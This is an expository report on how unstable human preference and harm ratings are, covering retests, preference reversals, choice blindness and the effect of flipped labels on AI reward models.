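Boerstler and colleagues found average instability of around 10–18% on controversial cases. On the four cases that divided people most, it ranged from 10.3% to 14.2%. These are shares of answers. A much larger share of people wavered, and only five of the 52 participants in the larger study gave the same answer every time to all six repeated cases.

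People also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. On the three hard cases in the larger study, 15, 20 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four people on each case split their answers almost evenly. If everyone had the same 86% chance of giving their usual answer each time, only about 5% of people answering 20 times (0.86²⁰) and about 22% of people answering ten times would never change their answer. The actual numbers were far higher. So some participants probably had a settled answer to a given case while others had almost none, and a developer needs results for each person to tell them apart.

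Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether people's general approach stayed the same. They fitted a separate model to each day's session and had the models predict every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Fitting errors explain part of the disagreement between models of the same person. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, the models still agreed only 88.6% of the time.

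Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. Stability was 93.1% across all repeated cases and 92.1% when the researchers counted only answers that took nine seconds or more. Participants in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. On the hard cases, people took a median of eight seconds over their unusual answers and six over their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since people were 99.0% stable on an easy case with all five differences.

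The better explanation is that people waver on close calls. On the hard cases, the rank correlation between stability and the gap in the two patients' fitted scores was 0.54. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because the weights were estimated from the same answers, and splitting evenly on a case would pull its two fitted scores together. The link between instability and slower answers also supports this explanation and doesn't depend on the weights, although Boerstler and colleagues say they have no causal evidence for either relationship. A developer with money for only a few repeats could start with the questions that took someone unusually long to answer.

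### What 68% agreement implies

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, tested preferences about AI answers directly. Participants compared two AI answers to a question they had once asked a chatbot, one that used personal information about them and one that didn't. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same side three days later | Agreement |
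|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

To interpret these numbers, suppose a person has a tendency to pick one answer with probability *p*, and follows it independently each time. The two choices match if the person picks the favored answer twice, with probability *p*², or the other answer twice, with probability (1 − *p*)². Setting the total to 68% gives

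$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^2 - p + 0.16 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.8$$

(The other solution, 0.2, describes the same person with the two options swapped.) So people who pick their favorite four times out of five would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, and a single label would be wrong about which option they usually pick 20% of the time. By the same formula, the 86% stability in the kidney studies corresponds to at least 76% agreement between two answers, which is close to the 73.9% for "much better".

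With 75 comparisons, the standard error of the agreement rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{75}} \approx 0.054$$

so a 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%, and *p* could be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.88. Even that is optimistic, because it treats the comparisons as independent when they came from only ten people. If answers from the same person were even mildly alike in how steady they were, with a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to roughly 54–82%.

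The calculation also assumes that nobody remembered their first answer, that nobody's view changed in three days, and that *p* is the same for every person and every pair. The last assumption is the weakest, given what happened in the kidney studies. If people instead had settled preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%, the settled pairs would contribute 36 points of agreement and the coin tosses 32, for the same total of 68%. Every label is somewhat informative if *p* is constant, but in the mixed case nearly two-thirds of the labels carry no information and the rest are perfect. A third answer wouldn't distinguish the two cases very well, but ten answers would, because about 11% of pairs would get ten identical answers if *p* is constant and 36% would in the mixed case.

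The formula doesn't account for the fact that participants could also answer "about the same". All 75 comparisons began with a preference for one side, and later switching to that answer apparently counted as a mismatch. Some people who didn't repeat their choice may therefore have lost their preference without switching sides. The option also lowers the agreement expected by chance. Someone who pressed the five buttons at random would choose the original side 40% of the time, and correcting for that rate would raise the score from 0.36 to about 0.47.

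Because of the retest, the researchers decided to fit and test their reward model only on "much better" labels, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favored one side. The stronger labels are probably more reliable, since Boerstler and colleagues found the same pattern with close calls. But the retest is weak evidence for the cutoff. The gap between the two groups is 15.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The cutoff also didn't remove all the unreliable labels, since people failed to repeat about one in four of their "much better" choices.

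The finished reward model predicted 72.8% of the retained choices, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% retest figure. That comparison may be too generous. If people choose their preferred option with the same probability on every pair, 73.9% agreement implies a probability of about 0.85, and the best possible model would predict 85% of choices. If the pairs were instead a mixture of settled preferences and random choices, the best possible model would predict only 74%. The reward model could therefore be about 1 point below the best possible accuracy or about 12 points below it.

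### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Most public datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and various chatbots. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score up to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated nearly identical content twice. In 136 pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points.

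In 44 of the cases, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical, yet the scores were 35 points apart on average. In the most striking case, a person wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and the person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Someone else gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as signs of confusion about the task and one (2%) as a real view that hadn't yet settled. The researchers had selected these cases because the scores disagreed, so the 57% doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings come from people with no opinion. Twenty-five non-attitudes would be 2.5% of a full set of 1,000 identical repeats, or 25% of a set of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues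 acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

The classification also relies on judgment. The researchers put all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the non-attitude group, largely because they couldn't think of a preference someone might have about a greeting. That is reasonable, but it means the link between bland content and non-attitudes comes partly from the sorting rule.

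The greeting's different scores may also come from the way PRISM collected ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that scores bunch at 1, 50 and 100, and that a 50 means the person didn't move the slider. The middle score for the greeting may therefore not be a rating, and several of the other examples also include a 50. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that after the opening turn participants rated two replies from the same chatbot at each step. A chatbot could produce the same greeting twice, so some of these "repeats" may have appeared side by side on one screen. If so, they show how people use a slider to rate identical replies, rather than how their preferences change over time.

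Ghafouri and colleagues also say that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half of similar pairs. A robustness check in the same paper gives a similar rate, 55% of 43,933 pairs, at the similarity threshold that produced the 19.9%. But that check may have matched pairs by prompt alone. Participants rated several replies to each prompt and had good reason to score them differently, so the 19.9%, which comes from a smaller count of pairs, is safer to rely on.

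### The same request in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody saw a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that were similar in meaning. They found seven pairs and judged three of them to be the same request in different words.

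On those three pairs, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Gaps of more than 30 points were more common for the reactor pair (24.2%) than for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5.0%).

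In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse. In 7.9% of cases, people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

The reworded prompts may not have been equivalent. Li and colleagues had an AI write 11 versions of each seed prompt, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and their final set could include two versions of the same seed, so some of the similar prompts may differ in harm by design. On the reactor pair, the average rating was 14.9 points lower for the second wording, which suggests that many people saw a real difference between the prompts. Arbitrary differences in individual ratings would tend to cancel out in the average. They nearly did on a pair about software security, where 22.2% of people gave scores more than 30 points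 apart but the averages differed by only 1.1 points.

In a follow-up, Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs. About 13%, which would be two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. This is consistent with the earlier evidence, but the survey is too small to add much.

### What the filtering removed

The finding that filtering flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm also comes from *PluriHarms*. The study had no repeated questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculating how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rated prompts on the same theme alike.

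The ratio compares ratings of different prompts on the same topic, rather than repeated ratings of one prompt, so it can make careful readers look inconsistent. Suppose one self-harm prompt asks what the academic literature reports and another asks for a method. A person who sensibly scores them 20 and 95 gets a higher ratio than someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm. This could happen often, because the dataset deliberately mixes mild and serious prompts. People with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that inconsistency biases ratings toward leniency, but it might instead arise because people who condemn whole topics get low ratios.

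To see how much the filter mattered, the researchers repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they used only people with below-median inconsistency, and on 11 when they used only the more inconsistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, these are 11.3% and 7.3%, or 18.7% together, which may be the source of the headline figure. In that case, removing the inconsistent people changed about one verdict in nine, rather than nearly one in five.

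Almost two-thirds of the prompts were written to be borderline, so some verdicts would also change if the researchers dropped half of the participants at random. Comparing the filter with random removal would show how many of the changes come from inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would make a better reward model.

### How this compares with attitudes to risk

Psychologists and economists have much larger retests to draw on. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people who answered questions about risk more than once. The 358 measures included people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, reports of how often they smoked or drank, and choices between gambles.

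The researchers estimated each type's reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported habits and only 0.25 for choices between gambles and similar tasks. Among habits, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behavior. Psychologists often look for a retest correlation of 0.8. Retest correlations fell as more time passed between answers, especially for self-descriptions and habits.

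We can put the AI studies on a roughly similar scale. When people use two answers equally often, the retest correlation equals kappa, so 68% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.36. For the kidney case with the nearly even split, the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.6. These numbers fall between those for gambles and self-descriptions. The comparison is loose, because Bagaïni and colleagues measured whether people kept their place relative to others, often over years, while the retest of AI answers pooled different questions over three days.

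People comparing two AI answers are making one specific choice at a time, much like people choosing between gambles. People's descriptions of their general attitudes are steadier, perhaps because they can draw on memories of many occasions. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that measures with several items were much more reliable than single questions. A developer who wants to know how much someone values brevity will probably learn more from 20 comparisons between answers of different lengths than from one, even if each comparison is unreliable.

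### What a steady answer can hide

A high retest score doesn't establish that a question measures what the researcher intended. In the data on risk, the average correlation between different measures was 0.17, and poor reliability explained very little of the mismatch. Someone could answer questions about gambles the same way each time, and those answers could still be a poor guide to how that person drives or invests.

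Very high consistency scores can be suspicious. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role, twice, months apart. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but changed many of the labels. AI models given the same task were more consistent. Shvets suggests that when a supposedly human annotator's labels are as stable as the boundaries, a model may have done the work. One reader and three myths are little evidence for a general test, but a developer who pays by the item and rewards consistency has reason to check.

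A retest is worst at catching a mistake that someone makes every time, like that of the annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Suppose a participant in the kidney survey reads "years on the waiting list: 7" as how many more years the patient can safely wait. The participant wants to help the most urgent cases, so they choose patients with low numbers. They would do this in all ten sessions, however the researcher shuffled the page, and score 100% for stability. The fitted model would then send people who had waited seven years to the back of the line.

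For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10–20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. In the kidney survey, it would be enough to ask the participant to explain the line about waiting in their own words.

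## Asking the same thing in a different form

The participant who misread the line about waiting years consistently answered the wrong question, and an interview can catch that. But people can understand every word, answer the same way each time a question is repeated, and still rank option A above option B when asked in one form and B above A when asked in another. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and a retest that repeats only one form can't detect it.

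### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known case involves gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

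Over many plays the two would pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but people usually asked more for the long shot:

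| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students chose the safer bet 51% of the time, and in 83% of those cases they put the higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put the higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. The students weren't indifferent between the bets. They rated how strongly they preferred their chosen bet from 1 to 4, and their ratings for the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they went on to reverse and 3.06 when they didn't.

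Careless answers can't produce this table on their own. Suppose people truly prefer the safer bet with probability *p*, and misreport their preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four cells in reading order, the error rates cancel out and leave

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)} = \frac{0.0258}{0.088} \approx 0.29$$

But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25. This account comes closest when *p* = 0.5, which would make reversals equally common in both directions.

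Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested 14 students individually and paid them their winnings. Each student answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third. Even in these final answers, when students chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time.

Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to make preference reversals disappear. For *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tightened the controls and strengthened the incentives, using bets like a 35/36 chance of winning $4 against an 11/36 chance of winning $16. People reversed about 56% of their choices of the safer bet when no money depended on their answers, and about 70% when it did. It is less certain that money increased reversals than that reversals persisted, because the percentages count only people who chose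 the safer bet, and playing for money can change which people choose it.

### Which of the two answers to believe

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people weigh the same facts differently when pricing a bet than when choosing between bets. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward, usually by too little. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The difference between the possible losses predicted which bet people chose, with a correlation of 0.82, but was not similarly correlated with prices. The ratio of the amounts to win correlated with prices (0.55) but not with choices (−0.03). One student explained that the value of a long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

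If that is right, each answer reflects what the person cared about when facing that type of question, and neither is a mistake. A developer therefore has to pick the type of question that best matches the AI's job. Side-by-side choices suit an AI that will pick one of two answers to show someone, but they may be a worse guide for an AI that has to decide whether a single answer is good enough to send.

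Another explanation is that people know which bet they prefer but are bad at turning that preference into a price. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman attributed most of the effect to people overpricing the long shot. A developer who accepts this explanation should train on the choices and ignore the prices.

A third possibility is that people's preferences are intransitive, or circular. Someone might prefer the long shot to a sure £8, the sure £8 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. That person's prices and choices would both be accurate reports of their preferences. As with Nadia's three patients, the developer would have to leave these options out.

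Circular answers are easy to find, but *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) shows that noise can create them. Imagine 100 people who like the two bets equally and value each at slightly less than a sure amount of money. Choices involving the long shot are noisier, so these people choose the long shot over the sure amount 27% of the time, but choose the safer bet over the sure amount only 7% of the time. The chance of the circle just described is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.50, or 12.6%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.50, or 2.6%. A researcher would see about 13 people going one way and three the other, and might report a systematic effect, although nobody in the group has a circular preference.

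To separate the explanations, Loomes and Pogrebna offered 184 people two bets, a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. People chose between the bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and sure amounts from £4 to £11, four times per amount. The amount at which someone switches from the bet to the money shows how much they value the bet, without their having to name a figure. In a separate task, people stated each bet's value on a slider that started at zero, with no mention of buying or selling.

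| Source of the values | Usually chose the safer bet, valued the long shot higher | Opposite reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person |
| Stated amounts | 117 people | 1 person |

So circular preferences explain only a small part of the effect, and nearly all of it came from the amounts people stated. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, and still chose the safer bet all eight times. The average stated value of the long shot was £18.32, compared with £6.55 from repeated choices. For the safer bet, the figures were £8.87 and £8.18.

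Still, people who stated a high value for one long shot tended to state a high value for another (rank correlation 0.92). But the correlation between a person's stated value for a long shot and the value implied by their choices about the same bet was only 0.17. A researcher who tested only one of the two methods would get orderly results but have little idea what the other would show.

I think Loomes and Pogrebna are right not to conclude that the choices are the true preferences, because values inferred from choices are naturally more likely to agree with choices.

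 The result supports training on choices when the AI will have to make similar choices. It doesn't show that the stated amounts were mistakes.

A person may also have no precise value to report. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give the example of someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20. That person can price it at $12 under one method and $18 under another without misreporting. An unsure person will more easily name a high price for a long shot, because £20 is a possible price for a bet that might pay £50 but absurd for one that pays at most £12. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants did vary much more when they valued the long shot repeatedly, with a median standard deviation of £2.89, compared with £0.58 for the other bet.

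### Whether practice and money remove the effect

Many economists reply that these experiments test people too early. According to the discovered-preference view, named in Plott's later work, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their answers reveal them. If so, a developer should train annotators longer and keep only their later answers.

*The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) studied the effects of markets, incentives and the form of the response, and Collins and James (2015) credit the study with reducing how often people reversed their preferences. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals became about equally common in both directions, which is closer to what noise would produce.

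Money or familiarity alone reduces the effect much less. Grether and Plott's incentives didn't remove it, and Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Gamblers are used to choosing bets, though they rarely have to price one in a casino. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants made well over a hundred decisions with real money at stake, but learned the result of only one, after they had finished.

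Feedback may therefore be the important part, and annotators seldom get any. A bidder who overpays finds out, but someone who prefers the more confident of two medical answers usually never learns whether the advice was sound. Where practical, a developer could let annotators run the code or cook the recipe before comparing the answers again. Kidney allocation has no equivalent, because participants cannot learn from any outcome how much weight age should have had.

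### Reversals that come from the fitted model

Sometimes the statistical model creates the reversal, even though the person's answers are fine. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) show in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that standard models of noisy choice can imply that a more cautious person picks the riskier bet more often.

A small calculation shows how. Economists often write the value of *x* dollars as

$$u(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-ax}}{a}$$

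where a larger *a* means more caution. Offer two people either $10 for certain or a 50% chance of $20, and convert the gap in value into a probability with the same logistic formula that reward models use. For someone with *a* = 0.1, the sure $10 is worth 6.32 and the gamble 4.32, so the model predicts that this person gambles 12% of the time. For a more cautious person with *a* = 0.5, the values are 1.99 and 1.00. The cautious person's gap is smaller, so the model treats the choice as closer to a coin toss and predicts gambling 27% of the time.

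Assuming less noise for the cautious person would fix this pair. But Sung and Wincelberg prove that for this value formula, and for another common one, no assumption about each person's noise removes the problem for every pair of bets. They also identify formulas that avoid the problem. If a researcher fits such a model to two sets of answers and finds that someone's attitude to risk has flipped, they should look at the raw choices before concluding that the person changed.

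### Justifying an answer they had rejected

Asking people to explain a choice also changes the form of the question, but Wu's choice-blindness experiment shows why it may not reveal which answer they meant. In the first choice-blindness experiments, psychologists showed people photographs of faces and secretly swapped the one they chose for the one they rejected. People missed 87% of the swaps.

Wu's 50 annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and justified ten of their choices, four of them after the page had swapped the answers. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One annotator had chosen an explanation linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

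The 200 justifications divide as follows:

| Justification | Number |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer on the page | 42 |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 69 |
| Too vague to trace | 71 |

The 42 cases are the reason to distrust a good explanation, but in the 69, annotators described the merits of one answer while looking at the other, presumably from memory. That is hard to explain if they had no reasons to begin with. AI models did most of the sorting, with manual checks, so the exact split is uncertain. A swap also counted as "undetected" if nobody objected at the time, and nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterward.

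Wu didn't show the same pairs again, so the experiment can't show whether the first choices were sound. The 91% figure also isn't an error rate for training data, because an ordinary annotation platform stores the choice the person made.

To check the first choice, a researcher should show the original pair again later, without a swap. Swaps are a poor routine check because they can change the preference being tested. In earlier studies that Wu cites, false feedback about preferred faces carried over into people's later choices, and reversing their answers on political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

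### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu randomly reversed some of the labels on 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset and measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it in one with 2 billion. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were wrong before any were reversed.

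Accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points even with 30% of labels reversed, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random reversals can shrink the score gap without changing the order. For example, if 95% of labels favor one answer in a pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of 2.94. Reversing 15% of the labels at random leaves 81.5% in that answer's favor (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15). The gap falls by about half, to 1.48, but the same answer still scores higher.

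Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. When half the training labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random. The scores the model gave its picks still rose with more candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

Label errors on close calls did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the closest pairs, 40% of the smaller model's preferences flipped, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. Reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs flipped 23%.

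Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what the model learns. In Bradley-Terry training, each label changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. A pair at 50-50 has a weight of 0.5, and one the model already gets right with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.05. Once the model has learned the obvious differences, most of what it still learns comes from close pairs. This explanation can't be complete, since a reversed label on a clear pair has a weight of 0.95 in the wrong direction. Wu's result also comes from two small models and one dataset.

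Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas someone who wavers on close pairs would reverse perhaps half of them. Reversing half weakens what the AI learns from those pairs but doesn't teach it the opposite. Changing the form of the question can be more like Wu's test, because it may shift many people's answers in the same direction. Collecting more answers in the same form won't average out this shift.

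### Choosing paired forms and reading the results

Rewording a prompt, as in the *PluriHarms* comparisons, is the mildest change of form. A stronger test changes what the person has to do. People judging AI answers can choose between two answers side by side and also rate each answer alone. People judging kidney patients can choose between two patients, in pairs where the waiting time varies, and separately say how many extra years of waiting would make up for a 20-year difference in age. Each person should answer in each form at least twice, with unrelated work in between, and half should start with each form.

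The two forms also need to convey the same information. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that speakers tend to mention survival when the rate is better than usual, so a listener can reasonably infer that it is. In one of their experiments, just over half of the participants thought a patient should be influenced by whether the doctor mentioned cures or failures. People who knew a lot about basketball were much less affected by whether a player had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of shots, probably because they already knew what was normal. The survey should therefore give both figures, along with the rate for a typical patient.

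The next step is to compare agreement within each form to agreement between them. Suppose a person picks their favorite 90% of the time when choosing and gives it the higher rating 80% of the time. Two choices will agree 82% of the time, and two ratings will agree 68% of the time. If both forms measure the same preference, a choice and a rating should agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74% of the time. This figure always falls between the other two when errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. If agreement between forms is clearly lower than agreement within either one, the form is probably changing the answer.

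When a person's answers about a pair differ between forms, slightly improving one option can help show whether they find the two equal or have no ranking. Someone who finds two patients exactly equal should favor either one if that patient had waited slightly longer. Someone who has no ranking may remain undecided even after the change, as McKenzie and colleagues explain, because a few months of waiting don't settle how to compare age with illness.

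| Pattern | Likely reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both forms agree, each time | The ranking doesn't depend on these forms | Use the label |
| Answers vary as much within a form as between forms | Wavering on a close call | Ask again before using it |
| Each form is steady but they disagree | The form changes what the person weighs | Use the form that matches the AI's task, or hold the pair back |
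| The forms agree once both give the same facts | One wording carried a hint | Keep the answers to the fuller wording |
| The forms disagree even after a small improvement | The person may have no ranking | Don't record a preference |

Suppose an annotator always picks a short answer over a long one when the two are side by side, but always rates the long one higher when each is shown alone. The long answer looks thorough until the short one beside it makes the padding obvious. If the AI's users will see only one answer to each question, it isn't clear that the side-by-side choice should take priority. The developer can show the annotator both results and ask which one should count, and should keep the pair out of the training set until then.

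## Telling random error from a change of mind

Suppose Nadia sees the same two kidney patients on two Mondays, presented the same way, and picks a different patient each time. She may have made a mistake on one of the days, or she may have changed her mind in between. Averaging her answers makes sense only if she made a mistake. Two rounds of answers can't show which happened, even with a thousand people, but three rounds can if some fairly strict assumptions hold.

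### Why two rounds are too few

The sociologist David Heise published the standard method in 1969, in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation*. It treats each answer as the person's view at the time plus random error, and allows the view to change between rounds. The method estimates reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that isn't error, and stability, which is the correlation between people's views in one round and in another. Nobody can observe stability directly, because the answers contain error.

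A researcher who asks the same questions twice can calculate only the correlation between the two sets of answers, which equals reliability multiplied by stability. Valera points out in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that this leaves one equation with two unknowns. A correlation of 0.6 could come from people whose views don't change but who answer carelessly (reliability 0.6, stability 1), or from people who report their views perfectly but keep revising them (reliability 1, stability 0.6).

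A third round adds two more equations. If *ρ* is the reliability and *s* the stability between two rounds, then

$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

Error lowers all three correlations by the same factor. Change does extra damage to the correlation between rounds 1 and 3, because people's views had two intervals in which to move. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities and leaves

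$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad \text{stability from round 1 to round 3} = \frac{r_{13}^2}{r_{12}\, r_{23}}$$

Suppose neighboring rounds correlate at 0.6 in three different surveys. The interpretation then depends entirely on the correlation between the first and last rounds:

| Correlation of rounds 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability between neighboring rounds | Stability from round 1 to 3 | Source of the instability |
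|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | All error |
| 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Some of each |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 | All change |

In the middle row, reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.48, or 0.75. Dividing 0.6 by 0.75 gives a stability of 0.8 between neighboring rounds, so stability across two intervals is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

Valera applied the method to 74 adults who took a knowledge test before a three-day course on family planning, right after it, and six months later. The first two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.59, which would normally count against a test. But the formulas gave a reliability of 0.98 and a stability of 0.60. The test was measuring knowledge well, and the correlation was low because the course had changed how the adults ranked.

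These correlations describe a group. To apply the method to Nadia alone, a researcher would compare her answers across many questions. If she picks each side about equally often, a correlation of 0.6 means she gives the same answer 80% of the time. In the three cases in the table, her first and third rounds would match on 80%, 74% or 68% of questions. With 100 questions, the gap between her two agreement rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a drop from 80% to 74% could easily be due to chance. She would have to answer around 400 questions three times each before a researcher could clearly distinguish a drop of that size from chance. In practice, a developer will learn more from three rounds about a pool of annotators than about any one of them.

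### When the formulas mislead

Heise's formulas assume that errors in one round are unrelated to errors in the next. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose people's views never change and the true reliability is 0.6, so all three correlations between rounds should be 0.6. If people half-remember their most recent answers, the correlation between neighboring rounds might rise to 0.7 while the correlation between rounds 1 and 3 stays at 0.6. The formulas would then give a reliability of 0.82 and a stability of 0.73 from round 1 to round 3, and a researcher would report a change of mind that never happened. Jagodzinski and Kühnel (1987), in *Estimation of Reliability and Stability in Single-Indicator Multiple-Wave Models*, recommend measuring reliability with a survey that has short gaps between rounds, but the memory problem is worst when the gaps are short.

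The method also assumes that a person's view in round 1 affects round 3 only through round 2. This assumption fails when someone tries a new rule for a week and then goes back to the old one. If neighboring rounds correlate at 0.5 and rounds 1 and 3 correlate at 0.6, the estimated stability from round 1 to round 3 is 0.6² / (0.5 × 0.5), or 1.44, although no correlation can exceed 1. A researcher can spot an impossible figure like this, but a milder violation gives a wrong figure that looks plausible. Chance can also produce impossible figures, as Valera found with a class of 30 students.

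A third assumption is that reliability is the same in every round. In 1970, David and James Wiley proposed a variant that instead assumes the amount of error is the same. If a public debate drives people's views further apart, for example, the same amount of error becomes a smaller share of the total variation, so reliability rises.

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied Heise's method on a large scale, using General Social Survey interviews with the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. For confidence in the people running the executive branch of government, the estimated reliability was 10.0, ten times the maximum. The method divides by the correlation between the first and third interviews, which was close to zero for this question. A new president had taken office between the second and third interviews, so people were judging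 a different administration even though the question's wording was the same. The same could happen when annotators rate "the assistant's usual tone" before and after an update.

Correlations also miss changes that everyone shares. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of people with "hardly any" confidence in banks rose from 15% to 42%. The estimated stability still averaged 0.72, because people largely kept their places relative to one another. A pool of annotators could all grow harsher toward long answers without lowering the stability estimate, so a researcher should also compare average ratings over time.

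The estimates were believable for most of the 265 questions. Median reliability was 0.92 for facts such as age and education, 0.66 for attitudes and 0.49 for beliefs about race. Hout and Hastings found that beliefs and values were much more stable than reliable. People gave different answers two years apart mainly because of error rather than a change in their underlying views.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, argues that the same type of model may exaggerate how stable people's media habits are. *Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models* (2014) describes how researchers with more than three rounds can loosen some of the assumptions. The function in R Documentation's *heise* uses the first, middle and last rounds by default. As a simpler check, a researcher with five rounds can run it on other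 sets of three and see whether the reliability estimates agree.

### No opinion, or a bad question

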